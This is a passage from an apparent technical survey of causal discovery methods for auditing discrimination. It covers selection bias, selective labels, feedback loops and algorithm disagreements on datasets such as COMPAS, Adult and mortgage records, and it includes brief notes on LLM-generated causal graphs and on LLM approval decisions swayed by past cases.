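2. Because nothing unrecorded affects both sex and the other variables, the share of applicants whom *d* would admit is the same among men and women. Call it *q*.
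3. The men who applied to *d* and got in are some of the men whom *d* would admit, so they make up at most *q* of all men.
4. The women who applied to *d* and did not get in make up at most 1 − *q* of all women.
5. The two shares therefore add up to at most 1.

For engineering, the sum is 80/400 + 60/200, or 50%, so the test does not detect the discrimination. The data are also consistent with a controlled direct effect of being a woman on the engineering admission rate of anywhere from −50 to +50 percentage points.

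Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to data on the six largest Berkeley departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities from a Bayesian posterior distribution, and every one satisfied the inequalities. They conclude that whether admissions were fair is "undecidable" from these data. They also prove that, with two sexes, two outcomes and any number of departments, any probabilities that satisfy the inequalities are compatible with some model in which sex has no direct effect on admission. Therefore, no other test using only these data on sex, department and outcome could show discrimination without additional assumptions.

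The Berkeley data could hardly have failed the test. The sum for a department cannot exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. The largest such total among the six departments is 44%, for a department where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied. The inequalities would therefore have held even if every department had admitted all its male applicants and rejected all its female applicants. The test can detect discrimination only if a large share of at least one sex applies to the same department.

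In a second dataset, the verdict on fairness depends on whether hidden common causes are assumed to be absent. At a large Dutch university, 6.57% of male PhD students and 3.68% of female ones graduated cum laude between 2011 and 2021, and the gap remained within academic fields. If nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of field and the award, the gap within fields means that sex had a direct effect on the award. When Bhadane and colleagues dropped that assumption, the data again satisfied the inequalities, and the verdict changed from unfair to undecidable.

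An ordinary statistical test either rejects a hypothesis or does not, so it is a poor fit for such questions. *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2026) therefore develops tests with three outcomes and applies them to the instrumental-variable inequalities. Another approach, sensitivity analysis, calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

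## Selection and feedback in decision records

Two columns can be associated because of how people got into the file, even if neither affects the other and they have no common cause. A bank has records only of people who applied, and a criminal court only of people whom somebody charged. Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection*. Obesity and mortality are positively correlated in the general population but could be negatively correlated among hospital patients, because an underweight patient may have a serious disease.

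### Who gets into the file

Suppose a bank's fraud team opens a file on every customer who is self-employed or has recently moved house. Half of the customers are self-employed, half have recently moved, and the two traits are independent.

| 1,000 customers | Recently moved | Not recently moved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 250, on file | 250, on file |
| Not self-employed | 250, on file | 250, not on file |

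Among the 750 people on file, everyone who is not self-employed has recently moved, but only half of the self-employed have. The correlation between self-employment and moving is −0.5 in these records and zero among all 1,000 customers. PC would link the two columns, and more records of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for the link. An analyst who knew that self-employment came first would draw the link as an arrow and wrongly conclude that self-employment makes people less likely to move.

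Inclusion in the file is a collider here, and the analyst cannot see it because it has the same value in every row. Colombo and colleagues count the absence of such selection as part of causal sufficiency, which PC's guarantee requires, so the guarantee does not cover this file.

Selection can also hide discrimination. Suppose police officers observe 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 200 in each group behave in a seriously suspicious way. Officers stop all of these people, and also stop 200 people in group 2 for minor things they ignore in group 1.

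| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Force used in serious stops | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Force used in minor stops | No stops | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Force used in all stops | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

If the records do not show how serious the behaviour was, group and force are independent among the people stopped, and PC deletes the link between them. But officers used force on 6% of the people they observed in group 1 and 12% in group 2. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) make the general point in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that if officers discriminate when choosing whom to investigate, the usual estimates from police records can understate discrimination or miss it.

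### Outcomes that follow only from a yes

The approval column is complete for everyone who applied, but the column for what happened afterwards usually is not. Wei (2020) explains in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that a lender sees repayment only if it makes the loan, a court sees whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail, and an employer sees job performance only if it hires the candidate. This is called the *selective labels* problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists examples from medical testing, child welfare and content moderation.

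Justifying a bank's decisions often requires the repayment column, although explaining them does not. Suppose the first bank, which approves only people with high income and low debt, claims that other applicants would default more often. The 200 people whose repayment it can observe all have high income and low debt, so its records contain no evidence about whether either one affects repayment. PC would delete the links between these two columns and repayment because both columns are constant, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that neither income nor debt matters.

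A common correction gives extra weight to approved people who resemble the refused ones, but it cannot work here because no approved person does. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the decider uses only information in the records.

Deciders often use information that isn't in the record, such as a defendant's manner in court. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with identical records, and 12 of the 60 reoffend. We don't know how many of the other 40 would have reoffended, so if the judge had released everyone, the reoffending rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers only by assuming that release is unrelated to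 the outcome among people with the same records, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release.

Differences between deciders can reveal outcomes that are missing from one decider's records. At the bank with two branches, North approves high earners with high debt and South does not, so North's records show how such people repay. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, formalise this idea by treating the decider as an instrumental variable. The comparison is fair only if each decider sees similar people, which is more plausible for judges who receive cases at random than for branches in different neighbourhoods.

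### The argument against common causal fairness models

Many causal fairness methods need to know what each person would have been like with a different protected attribute. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that the usual models cannot provide this for people in a selected dataset. Their main example is a model that predicts law school performance from college grades and test scores. Applied to sex, the argument runs as follows:

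1. Nearly all of these models assume that the noise terms are independent, and that no variable causes sex or shares a hidden cause with it.
2. Together, these assumptions imply *ignorability*. Let *X*(*a*) be the grades a person would have had if born with sex *a*. Ignorability means that *X*(*a*) is independent of the person's actual sex. The men in the data, had they been born female, would therefore have had the same distribution of grades as the women in the data.
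3. In the whole population, this is plausible, because sex at birth is close to random.
4. Whether someone applies to law school depends on both sex and grades.
5. Applying is therefore a common effect of sex and grades, and looking only at applicants opens a path between sex and *X*(*a*).
6. Under faithfulness, an open path means dependence, so ignorability fails among applicants.
7. No model that meets the assumptions in step 1 therefore gives the right counterfactuals for applicants.

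Suppose sex has no effect on grades, and half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women have high grades. Everyone with high grades applies, as do half of the men with low grades, but no women with low grades apply. Among applicants, 500 of the 750 men (67%) and all 500 women have high grades. A model that meets the assumptions in step 1 has to attribute this difference to sex. It implies that every male applicant would have had high grades if born female, which is false for a third of them. PC would also link sex and grades, and time order would direct the link from sex to grades.

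The model can also be unfair to the people it is meant to protect. Fawkes and colleagues imagine an applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who still gets good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional, but the model treats them like an average applicant without the disability.

A dataset can sometimes show that step 7 applies to it. If ignorability held among applicants, the share of high-grade women who would have applied had they been men would equal the share who did apply, multiplied by the men's overall application rate and divided by the women's. In the example this is 100% × 75% / 50% = 150%, which is impossible, so ignorability fails. Fawkes and colleagues apply this test to Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict high incomes. Given the numbers of men and women in Adult, ignorability requires that no kind of woman had more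 than a 47.5% chance of inclusion. But Adult includes everyone in the census data who meets fixed conditions, such as working more than zero hours, so women who meet them had a 100% chance. A dataset that passes the test may still violate ignorability.

A defender of these models could dispute steps 3, 4 or 6. Step 3 holds only approximately for sex, and Fawkes and colleagues reject it for race, because the race a child is born into is correlated with the parents' education and neighbourhood. Rejecting step 3 does not justify the models, though, because they need ignorability to hold among applicants. Step 4 is false for a full census or a random sample, but few decision records are either. Step 6 could fail if applications depended on sex and grades in exactly the proportions that preserve ignorability, but Fawkes and colleagues see no clear argument that this happens in practice.

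A more useful reply is that the argument does not show how large the error is. If 40% of the women with low grades had applied, 71% of female applicants would have had high grades, and the false effect of sex would have been 5 points instead of 33. But to make this reply, an auditor needs to know something about the people who did not apply.

The defender could also ask only what would happen if the sex listed on the application changed. As with perceived race, the answer would show whether the school treats otherwise identical applications differently, but not how much of a gap arises through grades.

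### What FCI can represent

FCI can run on selected data without any changes, but its output means less. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, a paper that dates from 1995, worked out the weaker reading. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, state it for each edge mark:

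- An arrowhead at a variable means that it affects neither its neighbour nor entry into the data.
- A tail means that it affects at least one of them.

For the fraud file, FCI returns `self-employed o–o moved`, which is correct but rules out none of the possibilities. A two-headed arrow still means that neither variable causes the other, but it no longer implies that they share a hidden common cause.

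In the FCI output that Spirtes and colleagues studied, a plain arrow from one variable to another still means that the first causes the second, but it also means that the first does not affect whether a case enters the data. So if the data include only applicants and sex influences who applies, FCI cannot correctly return a plain arrow from sex to admission, however much the school discriminates.

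Conclusions about people outside the file also require assuming that the causal graph is the same for them. Spirtes and colleagues mention a drug that affects survival in women but not in men. A graph learned from records of men alone would have no arrow from the drug to survival.

FCI's graph does not give the size of an effect either. Chen and Mooij provide an algorithm that takes the graph and returns either a formula for an effect among the selected people or "FAIL". "FAIL" means that at least one causal graph that fits FCI's output leaves the effect undetermined.

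FCI uses only independencies, so it loses some information about selection even with perfect data. In an example from Carey and colleagues, everyone on record has exactly one of three traits, and each trait is equally common. They give two causal graphs with selection. Only one could produce these records, but both correspond to the same graph of the kind that FCI searches for.

### Selection in structural causal models

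*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (Chen, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) shows how to turn a model with selection into an ordinary model of the selected people. The method merges the noise terms that selection has made dependent, gives them their joint distribution among the selected people, and removes the unrecorded variables.

Their example is a mechanic who sees only cars that have failed to start. A car starts if its battery is charged and its starter works. If each part fails independently in half of all cars, the mechanic's cars have the same proportions as the fraud file: a third have only a flat battery, a third have only a broken starter, and a third have both. With every battery charged, a third of these cars would start, compared with half of all cars. The new model gives the right answer for the mechanic's cars, and its graph has a two-headed arrow between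 battery and starter.

The choice of arrow between two variables can change an estimate. In data on Covid-19 patients in China and Italy, age and country are associated. An earlier analysis used an arrow from country to age, which implies that moving people to another country would immediately change their ages. If the arrow is two-headed instead, an analyst has to adjust for age before comparing the two countries' fatality rates.

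Carey and colleagues object that a two-headed arrow does not show the difference between selection and a hidden common cause. Suppose the records include only people with the same value for two yes-or-no variables. Setting the first variable to "no" before selection means everyone selected also has "no" for the second. With a hidden common cause and no selection, setting the first would not change the second. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij deal with this by marking the variables that affect selection and advising analysts not to use the new model for interventions on them.

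It also matters whether an intervention comes before or after selection. If every self-employed person already in the fraud file took a salaried job, two thirds of the people on file would still have recently moved. If every customer had been salaried before the team opened its files, everyone on file would have recently moved. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that algorithms can give wrong results when they treat these cases alike. In the paper's example, blood glucose and hearing are unrelated in the general population, but both contribute to Alzheimer's disease. If a trial lowers glucose in Alzheimer's patients, standard algorithms infer that hearing affects glucose. A bank that tests a new policy on its existing customers could make the same kind of mistake.

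Cut-offs do less damage when the columns are continuous. If the records include everyone whose values *x* fall in some region and nobody else, then inside that region

log *p*(*x* | recorded) = log *p*(*x*) − log P(recorded)

The last term is a constant, so the slope of the log density is the same as in the full population. Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, use this to recover the whole graph without knowing the cut-off. Their method works for additive noise models other than linear Gaussian ones. It does not cover people who stay away for unrecorded reasons. It also needs densities with slopes, which yes-or-no columns such as group and approval do not have.

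### When decisions change the applicants

The methods compared earlier all assume acyclicity, meaning that no variable affects itself through a chain of other variables. Lending data can violate this if the columns have no dates, because income affects approval, and a loan that pays for training or a delivery van can raise income. Dated columns remove the loop, since income in year 1 affects approval in year 1, which affects income in year 2.

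The loop remains if staff overwrite the income field at each application and the file records only whether the bank has ever approved a loan. Spirtes and colleagues warn that the Markov condition does not generally hold in populations with feedback. Günther and colleagues cite a proof that PC is still consistent when the true graph has cycles. But PC usually outputs a class of graphs without cycles, so an arrow from income to approval in that output is not evidence that loans have no effect on income.

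Dates also help show where a gap came from. Suppose a bank lends to 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 in year 1, choosing at random within each group. The loans move half the low-income recipients into the high-income category. In year 2 the bank ignores group and approves a random half of high-income applicants.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High income before the first loans | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
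| High income in year 2 | 290 of 500 (58%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |
| Approved in year 2 | 145 of 500 (29%) | 115 of 500 (23%) |

In the year 2 records, approval is independent of group given income. An auditor with only these records would report that the bank does not discriminate and that the 6-point gap is due to income. This is correct for year 2, but the incomes differ only because the bank discriminated in year 1. The auditor needs the earlier decisions to find this out. Even then, if people refused in year 1 do not apply again, the year 2 file is a selected sample.

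### When the rule changes

Suppose a bank tightens its approval rule in July, and most of group 2 applies after July. The pooled records then show a false link between group and approval, as they did for the bank with two branches. Adding a column for the period removes this link.

As with branch names, an arrow from this column represents only unrecorded differences between the periods. Günther and colleagues note that CD-NOD, an earlier method for changing data, focuses on smooth changes over time. A new lending threshold, however, usually takes effect overnight. If the analyst does not know when the rule changed, the Regime-PCMCI method can search for the periods and the graphs together.

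A change in the approval rule can also help show which way a causal arrow points. If income affects approval, a new rule changes the approval rate but not the distribution of incomes among applicants. If approval affected income instead, a new rule would normally change incomes too. Luo and colleagues describe this asymmetry as a basis for causal discovery from interventions. This reasoning assumes that people do not respond to the new rule.

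### When people adapt to the rule

People who know the rule often respond to it. Suppose a lender announces that it will approve anyone with at least $5,000 in the bank on the day they apply. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 have that much, and 90% of them would repay a loan. Of the other 600, 60% would repay. Suppose 200 of those 600 borrow from relatives for a day to reach $5,000, and they are as likely to repay as the rest of the 600. The lender then approves 400 + 200 = 600 people, of whom 360 + 120 = 480, or 80%, repay.

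A high balance still causes approval, so that part of the explanation still holds. But the balance now predicts repayment less well, and the rule affects balances as well as decisions. An analyst who compared records from before and after the announcement would see both change, and could no longer use the asymmetry to determine the direction of the causal arrow.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this problem with missing outcomes. ("Performative" predictions change what they predict.) In one example, a lender's model accepts only one kind of person, and everyone it accepts has a good outcome. Retraining only on accepted people gives the lender no information about how the others would have done.

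Past decisions can also affect later ones even when the applicants stay the same. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven language models that were given three earlier cases with each new request. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points. Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions in this way. In records from such a system, part of the reason for a decision is in other applicants' rows, so an algorithm that treats the rows as independent will not find it.

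## What the algorithms return on standard fairness datasets

Researchers who apply causal discovery to fairness mostly use the same few public datasets, so their results are easy to compare. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) ran several algorithms on simulated data, COMPAS and Adult, and used each resulting graph to estimate discrimination. They set α to 0.01 and gave the algorithms only a rough time order.

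### A test with a known answer

The simulation has six variables connected by seven arrows, and each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. From 100,000 records, PC, FCI and GES all found the right links and directed four of them, which is as many as the independencies determine. LiNGAM directed every link but returned the wrong graph. It recovered the true graph when the noise was uniform instead.

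That success also depended on a setting. LiNGAM drops links whose estimated weight is below a threshold, and with a threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.05 it added a false arrow. The researchers could see that 0.05 was the better choice because they had built the graph themselves. Nobody has the true graph for COMPAS or Adult. (LiNGAM was not an option for those two datasets anyway, because they mix categories with amounts.)

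### Race and age in COMPAS

The COMPAS data had five columns: race, sex, age, number of prior offences, and recidivism within two years. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2022), a longer preprint of the same study, reports a sample of 5,915 black and white defendants. Race, sex and age came first in the time order, then prior offences, then recidivism.

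PC and FCI drew an edge between race and recidivism. GES and SBCN, a method described below, did not. The disagreement matters because the paper counts any direct effect of race as discrimination. It counts effects that run through age or sex as indirect discrimination, and treats effects that run through prior offences as explained. These are moral judgements made before the algorithms were run.

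PC left the race–age and race–sex links undirected, so the researchers tried each direction. Positive numbers mean discrimination against non-white defendants:

| Direction of the two links | Indirect discrimination | Allowed by PC's graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Race → age, race → sex | 0.096 | Yes |
| Race → age, sex → race | −0.018 | Yes |
| Age → race, race → sex | −0.064 | Yes |
| Age → race, sex → race | 0 | No, it adds a collider at race |

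The paper stresses that reversing a single edge changes the estimate from discrimination against black defendants to discrimination in their favour. But all three graphs that PC allows are wrong, because each has race affecting age, sex or both, and a person's race doesn't affect when they were born or what sex they are. Their estimates of indirect discrimination are therefore wrong too.

Selection is a more plausible reason for the link between race and age, since everyone in the file had been arrested. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, half of them under 30. Police arrest 20% of the young people in group 1 and 10% of everyone else. Among those arrested, 60% of the young people and 30% of the older people are arrested again, in both groups.

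| Arrested again | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 30 or over | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All | 75 of 150 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) |

Group and age are unrelated in the population but related in the arrest file. An analyst who draws an arrow from group to age will report that group has a total effect of 5 points on rearrest, while one who compares people of the same age will find no effect.

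The total effects in the study differ in the same way. The estimate is 0.125, the raw difference between the groups, if race affects both age and sex. It is 0.050 if neither age nor sex is an effect of race, as in FCI's graph. The lower figure is easier to defend because it comes from comparing defendants of the same age and sex.

FCI's graph is probably wrong too. The paper interprets it as showing that age and sex affect race, which is no more plausible than the reverse. FCI's arrowheads at race would also be correct if hidden common causes produced the links. But the arrowheads imply that race does not affect who enters the dataset, and the police may well have considered race when making arrests.

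### Causes that raise probabilities

A Suppes–Bayes causal network (SBCN) uses a different definition of cause, from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which a cause comes before its effect and makes the effect more probable. The nodes are yes-or-no statements such as "female" or "not hired". The algorithm considers an arrow wherever both conditions hold, then uses BIC to choose which arrows to keep. Each arrow's weight is how much the cause raises the probability of the effect.

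To measure discrimination against women, an analyst starts many random walks at "female". Each walk follows the arrows and is more likely to take heavier ones. The score is the share of walks that reach "not hired" before "hired".

This score can be badly misleading. In the loan example, being in group 2 raises the probability of a low income by 20 points, and a low income raises the probability of refusal by 40 points. Neither raises the probability of approval, so every walk from group 2 ends in refusal and, for the same reason, every walk from group 1 ends in approval. The score is therefore 100% discrimination, even though the bank approves 16% of group 2 and treats applicants with the same income the same way.

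Similarly, the COMPAS network connected recidivism only to non-white defendants and its absence only to white defendants, so the walks would have shown total discrimination. Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues therefore dropped the walks and read the network as an ordinary causal graph. That reading also requires causal sufficiency, because when two events share a hidden cause, the earlier one can raise the probability of the later one without causing it.

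### Sex and age in Adult

For Adult, Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 people and seven columns: age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours, and whether income exceeded $50,000. Only SBCN linked sex directly to income. PC, FCI and GES all left the link between sex and age undirected, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Direction | Indirect discrimination against women (PC and FCI) | Total effect (GES) |
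|---|---|---|
| Sex → age | 0.184 | 0.196 |
| Age → sex | −0.003 | 0.157 |

Effects through age or marital status count here as discrimination, and any effect whose path includes education counts as explained. If the link runs from age to sex, the explained effect under PC and FCI is as high as 0.132. So the same algorithm, run on the same file, can attribute most of the gap either to discrimination or to education.

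As with race, neither direction makes sense for the link between sex and age, and selection is the more likely reason for it. Adult includes only people who worked more than zero hours, so if women and men leave paid work at different ages, sex and age will be related among those who remain. An analyst should then compare men and women of the same age, which favours the second row. This choice does not rule out discrimination by employers, because the "explained" part includes a path from sex through education and marital status to income.

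### Adult again, with a different answer

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, October 2026) reports another analysis of Adult, in which PC and GES did find a direct edge from sex to income.

| | Binkytė and colleagues | Zanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | Seven | The same kinds of columns, plus race, occupation and relationship |
| Threshold α | 0.01 | Not reported |
| Time order | Three stages | Not reported |
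| Direct edge from sex to income, PC | No | Yes |
| Direct edge from sex to income, GES | No | Yes |
| Direct edge from sex to income, FCI | No | Unresolved |

An auditor who used the PC algorithm would have told employers in 2023 that sex had no direct effect on income, but would have told them in 2026 that it did.

The extra columns alone should not produce this change, because adding columns can remove links among the original variables but should never create them. PC deleted the link in 2023 because sex and income were independent given some set of the seven columns. Those columns are still available when the analyst adds others, so with correct tests and valid assumptions PC would delete the link again.

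In practice, PC can miss a set of columns that separates two variables, because it only tries sets of columns that are still neighbours of one of them. The relationship column makes this more likely because it partly duplicates the sex and marital status columns, with values such as "husband" and "wife". If PC deletes the link between marital status and income because the relationship column makes marital status redundant, it may never test the set that separated sex from income in 2023.

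GES could also keep the edge because BIC penalises each extra probability, and a column with many values needs many of them. Sex has only two values, so it can partly substitute for a more informative column, such as relationship, with a smaller penalty.

The settings could also be responsible. PC keeps more links when α is higher or the sample is larger, and the full Adult dataset has 48,842 people. If the researchers turned categories into numbers and tested for linear correlation, some dependence could remain after adjustment. Running the 2026 settings on the 2023 columns would show whether the columns or the settings matter more, but neither paper includes that comparison.

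The three graphs in the 2026 study also differ. PC found several further paths from sex to income. GES found no directed path from race to income. FCI found a fully directed path to income only from marital status, and the study treats FCI's partly directed edges as unresolved. The study notes that "no path from race under this specification" is a much weaker claim than "race does not affect income".

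### Dutch jobs and German loans

Binkytė-Sadauskienė and colleagues also analysed a Dutch census file of 60,420 people, with occupation as the outcome. All four methods gave a total effect of about 0.3 against women. But PC and FCI allowed 17 causal paths from sex to occupation, while GES allowed only four. The methods therefore gave similar estimates of the disadvantage but different explanations of how it arises.

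In a German credit file with 1,000 people, the outcome was whether a borrower defaulted:

| Method | Paths from sex to default | What an auditor would report |
|---|---|---|
| GES | None | Sex has no effect |
| FCI | Through the size of the loan | The whole effect is explained |
| SBCN | Through age | The whole effect is indirect discrimination |
| PC | Up to four paths | A total effect between 0.021 and 0.074 |

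The effects and the sample are both small, so some of these differences may come from tests with low statistical power. The path through age has the same problem as in the Adult dataset, because sex does not affect age.

One way to choose between such graphs is to check which one reproduces the data best. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compares PC, GES and an algorithm called SIMY by generating new records from their graphs and measuring how many could pass as real. GES did best on a bank dataset and worst on a student dataset, while on Adult both GES and SIMY beat PC. This is a reasonable check on whether a graph fits the data, but it cannot distinguish between equivalent graphs.

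### Heart failure and one expert's graph

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared the algorithms' output with a graph drawn by a medical expert. Their data cover 299 patients with heart failure and 13 variables, including gender, smoking, diabetes, blood measurements and death. The expert's graph links 27 of the 78 pairs of variables. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, the algorithms did as follows:

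| Method | Links shared with the expert | Other links | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| GES | 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| LiNGAM | 10 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.77 |

Recall is the share of the expert's links that the algorithm found, and precision is the share of the algorithm's links that the expert drew. A graph with no links would differ from the expert's graph in 27 places. The PC and FCI graphs each differ from the expert's in 24 places, and the LiNGAM graph, the closest match, differs in 20.

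With so few patients, the algorithms were likely to miss weak links. But the expert may also be wrong. The paper acknowledges that its graph relies on one expert and the medical literature, and that it contains loops, which none of the four algorithms can return. The graph also treats poor follow-up as a cause of death. The follow-up column records how long doctors monitored each patient, and death ends the monitoring, so at least part of that link runs the other way.

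The estimated effects of gender on death changed sign with the choice of graph, but this could easily be noise, since the standard deviations with the expert's graph were above 39 percentage points. The direct effect was −6.9 percentage points with the expert's graph and +3.2 with FCI's, and the indirect effect went from −4.5 to +5.0.

The two graphs differ more clearly in how they classify the other variables. In the expert's graph, several of them carry some of gender's effect on death, but in FCI's graph only ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) does. The analysis then treats the rest as confounders, which implies that diabetes, for example, influences gender or shares a cause with it. It classifies diabetes this way only because FCI found too few links to place it between gender and death.

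### Asking a language model for the graph

A language model can also propose a causal graph from the names and descriptions of the columns. This avoids some of the problems above, since a model is unlikely to suggest that race affects age. But it creates a more basic problem for decision data, because a method that reads only column names can't distinguish the two banks in the earlier example. Both banks have the same columns, even though only the second discriminates.

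*Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (Zanna and Sano, 2025) uses the data only to help choose which pairs of variables to ask GPT-4 about. The method scores each pair based on how strongly the two variables are associated, how confident the model is and how often the method has already asked about them. It then asks GPT-4 whether one variable in the highest-scoring pair causes the other. If the answer is yes, the method adds an arrow unless this would create a loop.

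They measure fairness partly by counting the paths from sex or race to the outcome. The count is a poor measure of discrimination because one strong path can matter more than ten weak ones.

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested three ways of questioning a model:

- **Pairwise**: ask about each pair of variables separately.
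- **Breadth-first**: ask which variables have no causes, then ask what each variable affects, one at a time.
- **Whole graphs**: ask for three complete graphs, merge the best two, and ask the model to edit the result.

One test used a published graph of Alzheimer's disease with 11 variables and 19 arrows. In that graph, sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. The researchers ran each method five times and fitted a linear model to 100 simulated records for each resulting graph. They then checked whether the fitted model led to the right conclusion about the effect of sex. The true graph gives an effect of −0.57 (95% interval −0.70 to −0.44).

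| Method | Average errors in the graph | Runs with the right verdict on sex |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 17.8 | 1 of 5 |
| Breadth-first | 13.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Whole graphs | 9.4 | 0 of 5 |

The method with the fewest errors overall never produced the correct verdict. In four of its five runs, the final graph had no edges connected to sex, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. The model had removed most of the missing edges in the editing step, when the researchers asked it to cut weakly justified ones. A missing edge from sex to brain volume counts as only one error in the graph, but it removes the whole effect.

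The pairwise method made a different mistake, adding a direct arrow from sex to the test score in four runs. In one of those runs, the verdict had the wrong sign.

Ordinary algorithms did little better on the same 100 records. PC and NOTEARS found no path from sex to the score. GES gave the right verdict for the wrong reason. It found nine paths whose effects largely cancelled, and it got the sign of the effect along the true path wrong.

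The 12 wrong verdicts out of 15 came from the July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which is far weaker than current models, so they are little evidence of how often a current model would fail. The problem of the two banks does not depend on how good the model is.

### From outcomes to decisions

The target variables in these datasets (recidivism, income, default and death) are outcomes rather than decisions. No judge decided that a defendant would reoffend, and no single employer decided who in the census would earn more than $50,000. Even a perfect causal graph of these datasets would therefore not explain a decision.

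A few studies do use a decision or a recommendation as the outcome. Sani and colleagues' study of image classifiers, discussed earlier, is one example. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies FCI to the COMPAS score, with race, age, sex, charge degree and prior offences as the possible causes. The score is the right outcome for learning about the software, but the dataset contains only a few of the facts used to compute it.

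The paper used background knowledge to settle edges that FCI left open. It ruled out any direct edge between race, age and sex, and any arrow from the criminal record to them. The first rule avoids the mistake of treating age as an effect of race. But if selection has made race and age dependent in the dataset, a graph with no connection between them does not fit the data, and the analyst still has to account for the dependence another way.

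### Homicide judgments

*Can Causal Discovery Algorithms Help in Generating Legal Arguments?* (Wasmatkar, Adhikary et al., 2026) applied six algorithms to court judgments. Legal experts read 150 homicide cases and marked which of 17 concepts appeared in each, such as "riot", "property dispute" and "life imprisonment". The researchers kept only the edges that more than one algorithm found.

At least three algorithms agreed on each of the six remaining edges. None of these edges pointed to life imprisonment or a death sentence, so the study found no agreed cause of the courts' main sentencing decisions.

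Three edges point to "political rivalry", which occurs in only two of the 150 cases. Another runs from "physical assault" to "property dispute":

| | Property dispute | No property dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assault | 5 | 65 |
| No physical assault | 0 | 80 |

The paper derives a legal argument from this table: if there was no physical assault, then with probability 1 the killing was not about property. Eighty cases without an exception cannot establish a probability of 1. If the true rate of property disputes among such cases were 3%, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 80. The evidence for a link between assault and property disputes is not strong either. If the two were unrelated, there would be about a 2% chance that all five disputes would fall among the assault cases, and 17 concepts form 136 pairs, so a few results like this could appear by chance.

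The arrow also points the wrong way, because a dispute over property comes before the killing it motivates. The edges into political rivalry, including one from delays by the prosecution, have the same problem. The paper calls these "predictive causes" and accepts that the true causes of political rivalry are different. Specifying a time order before the search would have ruled out such arrows.

Agreement among algorithms is only weak evidence here that a result is correct. PC, GES and the others all run on the same 150 rows, so they can all pick up the same chance pattern. Algorithms that share an assumption also tend to fail together when it is false.

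### Lenders and clinicians

US mortgage records contain lenders' actual decisions. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) reports that in New York in 2022, lenders denied 17.0% of 6,744 black applicants and 9.5% of 82,721 white applicants. Black applicants also had lower incomes, more debt relative to income, and larger loans relative to the value of the home. The paper treats the whole 7.5-point gap as the total effect of race and divides it among such factors.

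Researchers usually supply the graph in that kind of analysis. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) assumes a graph over six of the more than 100 variables in a dataset of 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin. *Privilege Scores* (2025) also assumes a graph for mortgage data and leaves causal discovery to future work. It finds that most of the racial disadvantage does not run through the recorded features. That part could be direct discrimination or could run through something missing from the data, and the graph does not distinguish between the two.

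In patient notes, the closest thing to a decision is the clinician's choice of words. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024) applies PC and FCI to counts of judgemental, stigmatising and other loaded terms. Both algorithms returned race as a cause of judgemental and stigmatising terms, and gender as the only demographic cause of negative ones. Their agreement is some evidence for these edges, but other edges appeared, vanished or changed direction when PC's significance level α was varied between 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Clinicians may also write differently about different illnesses, so the arrows from race are credible only if the analysis accounts for the patient's condition.

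### Judges who know more than the file

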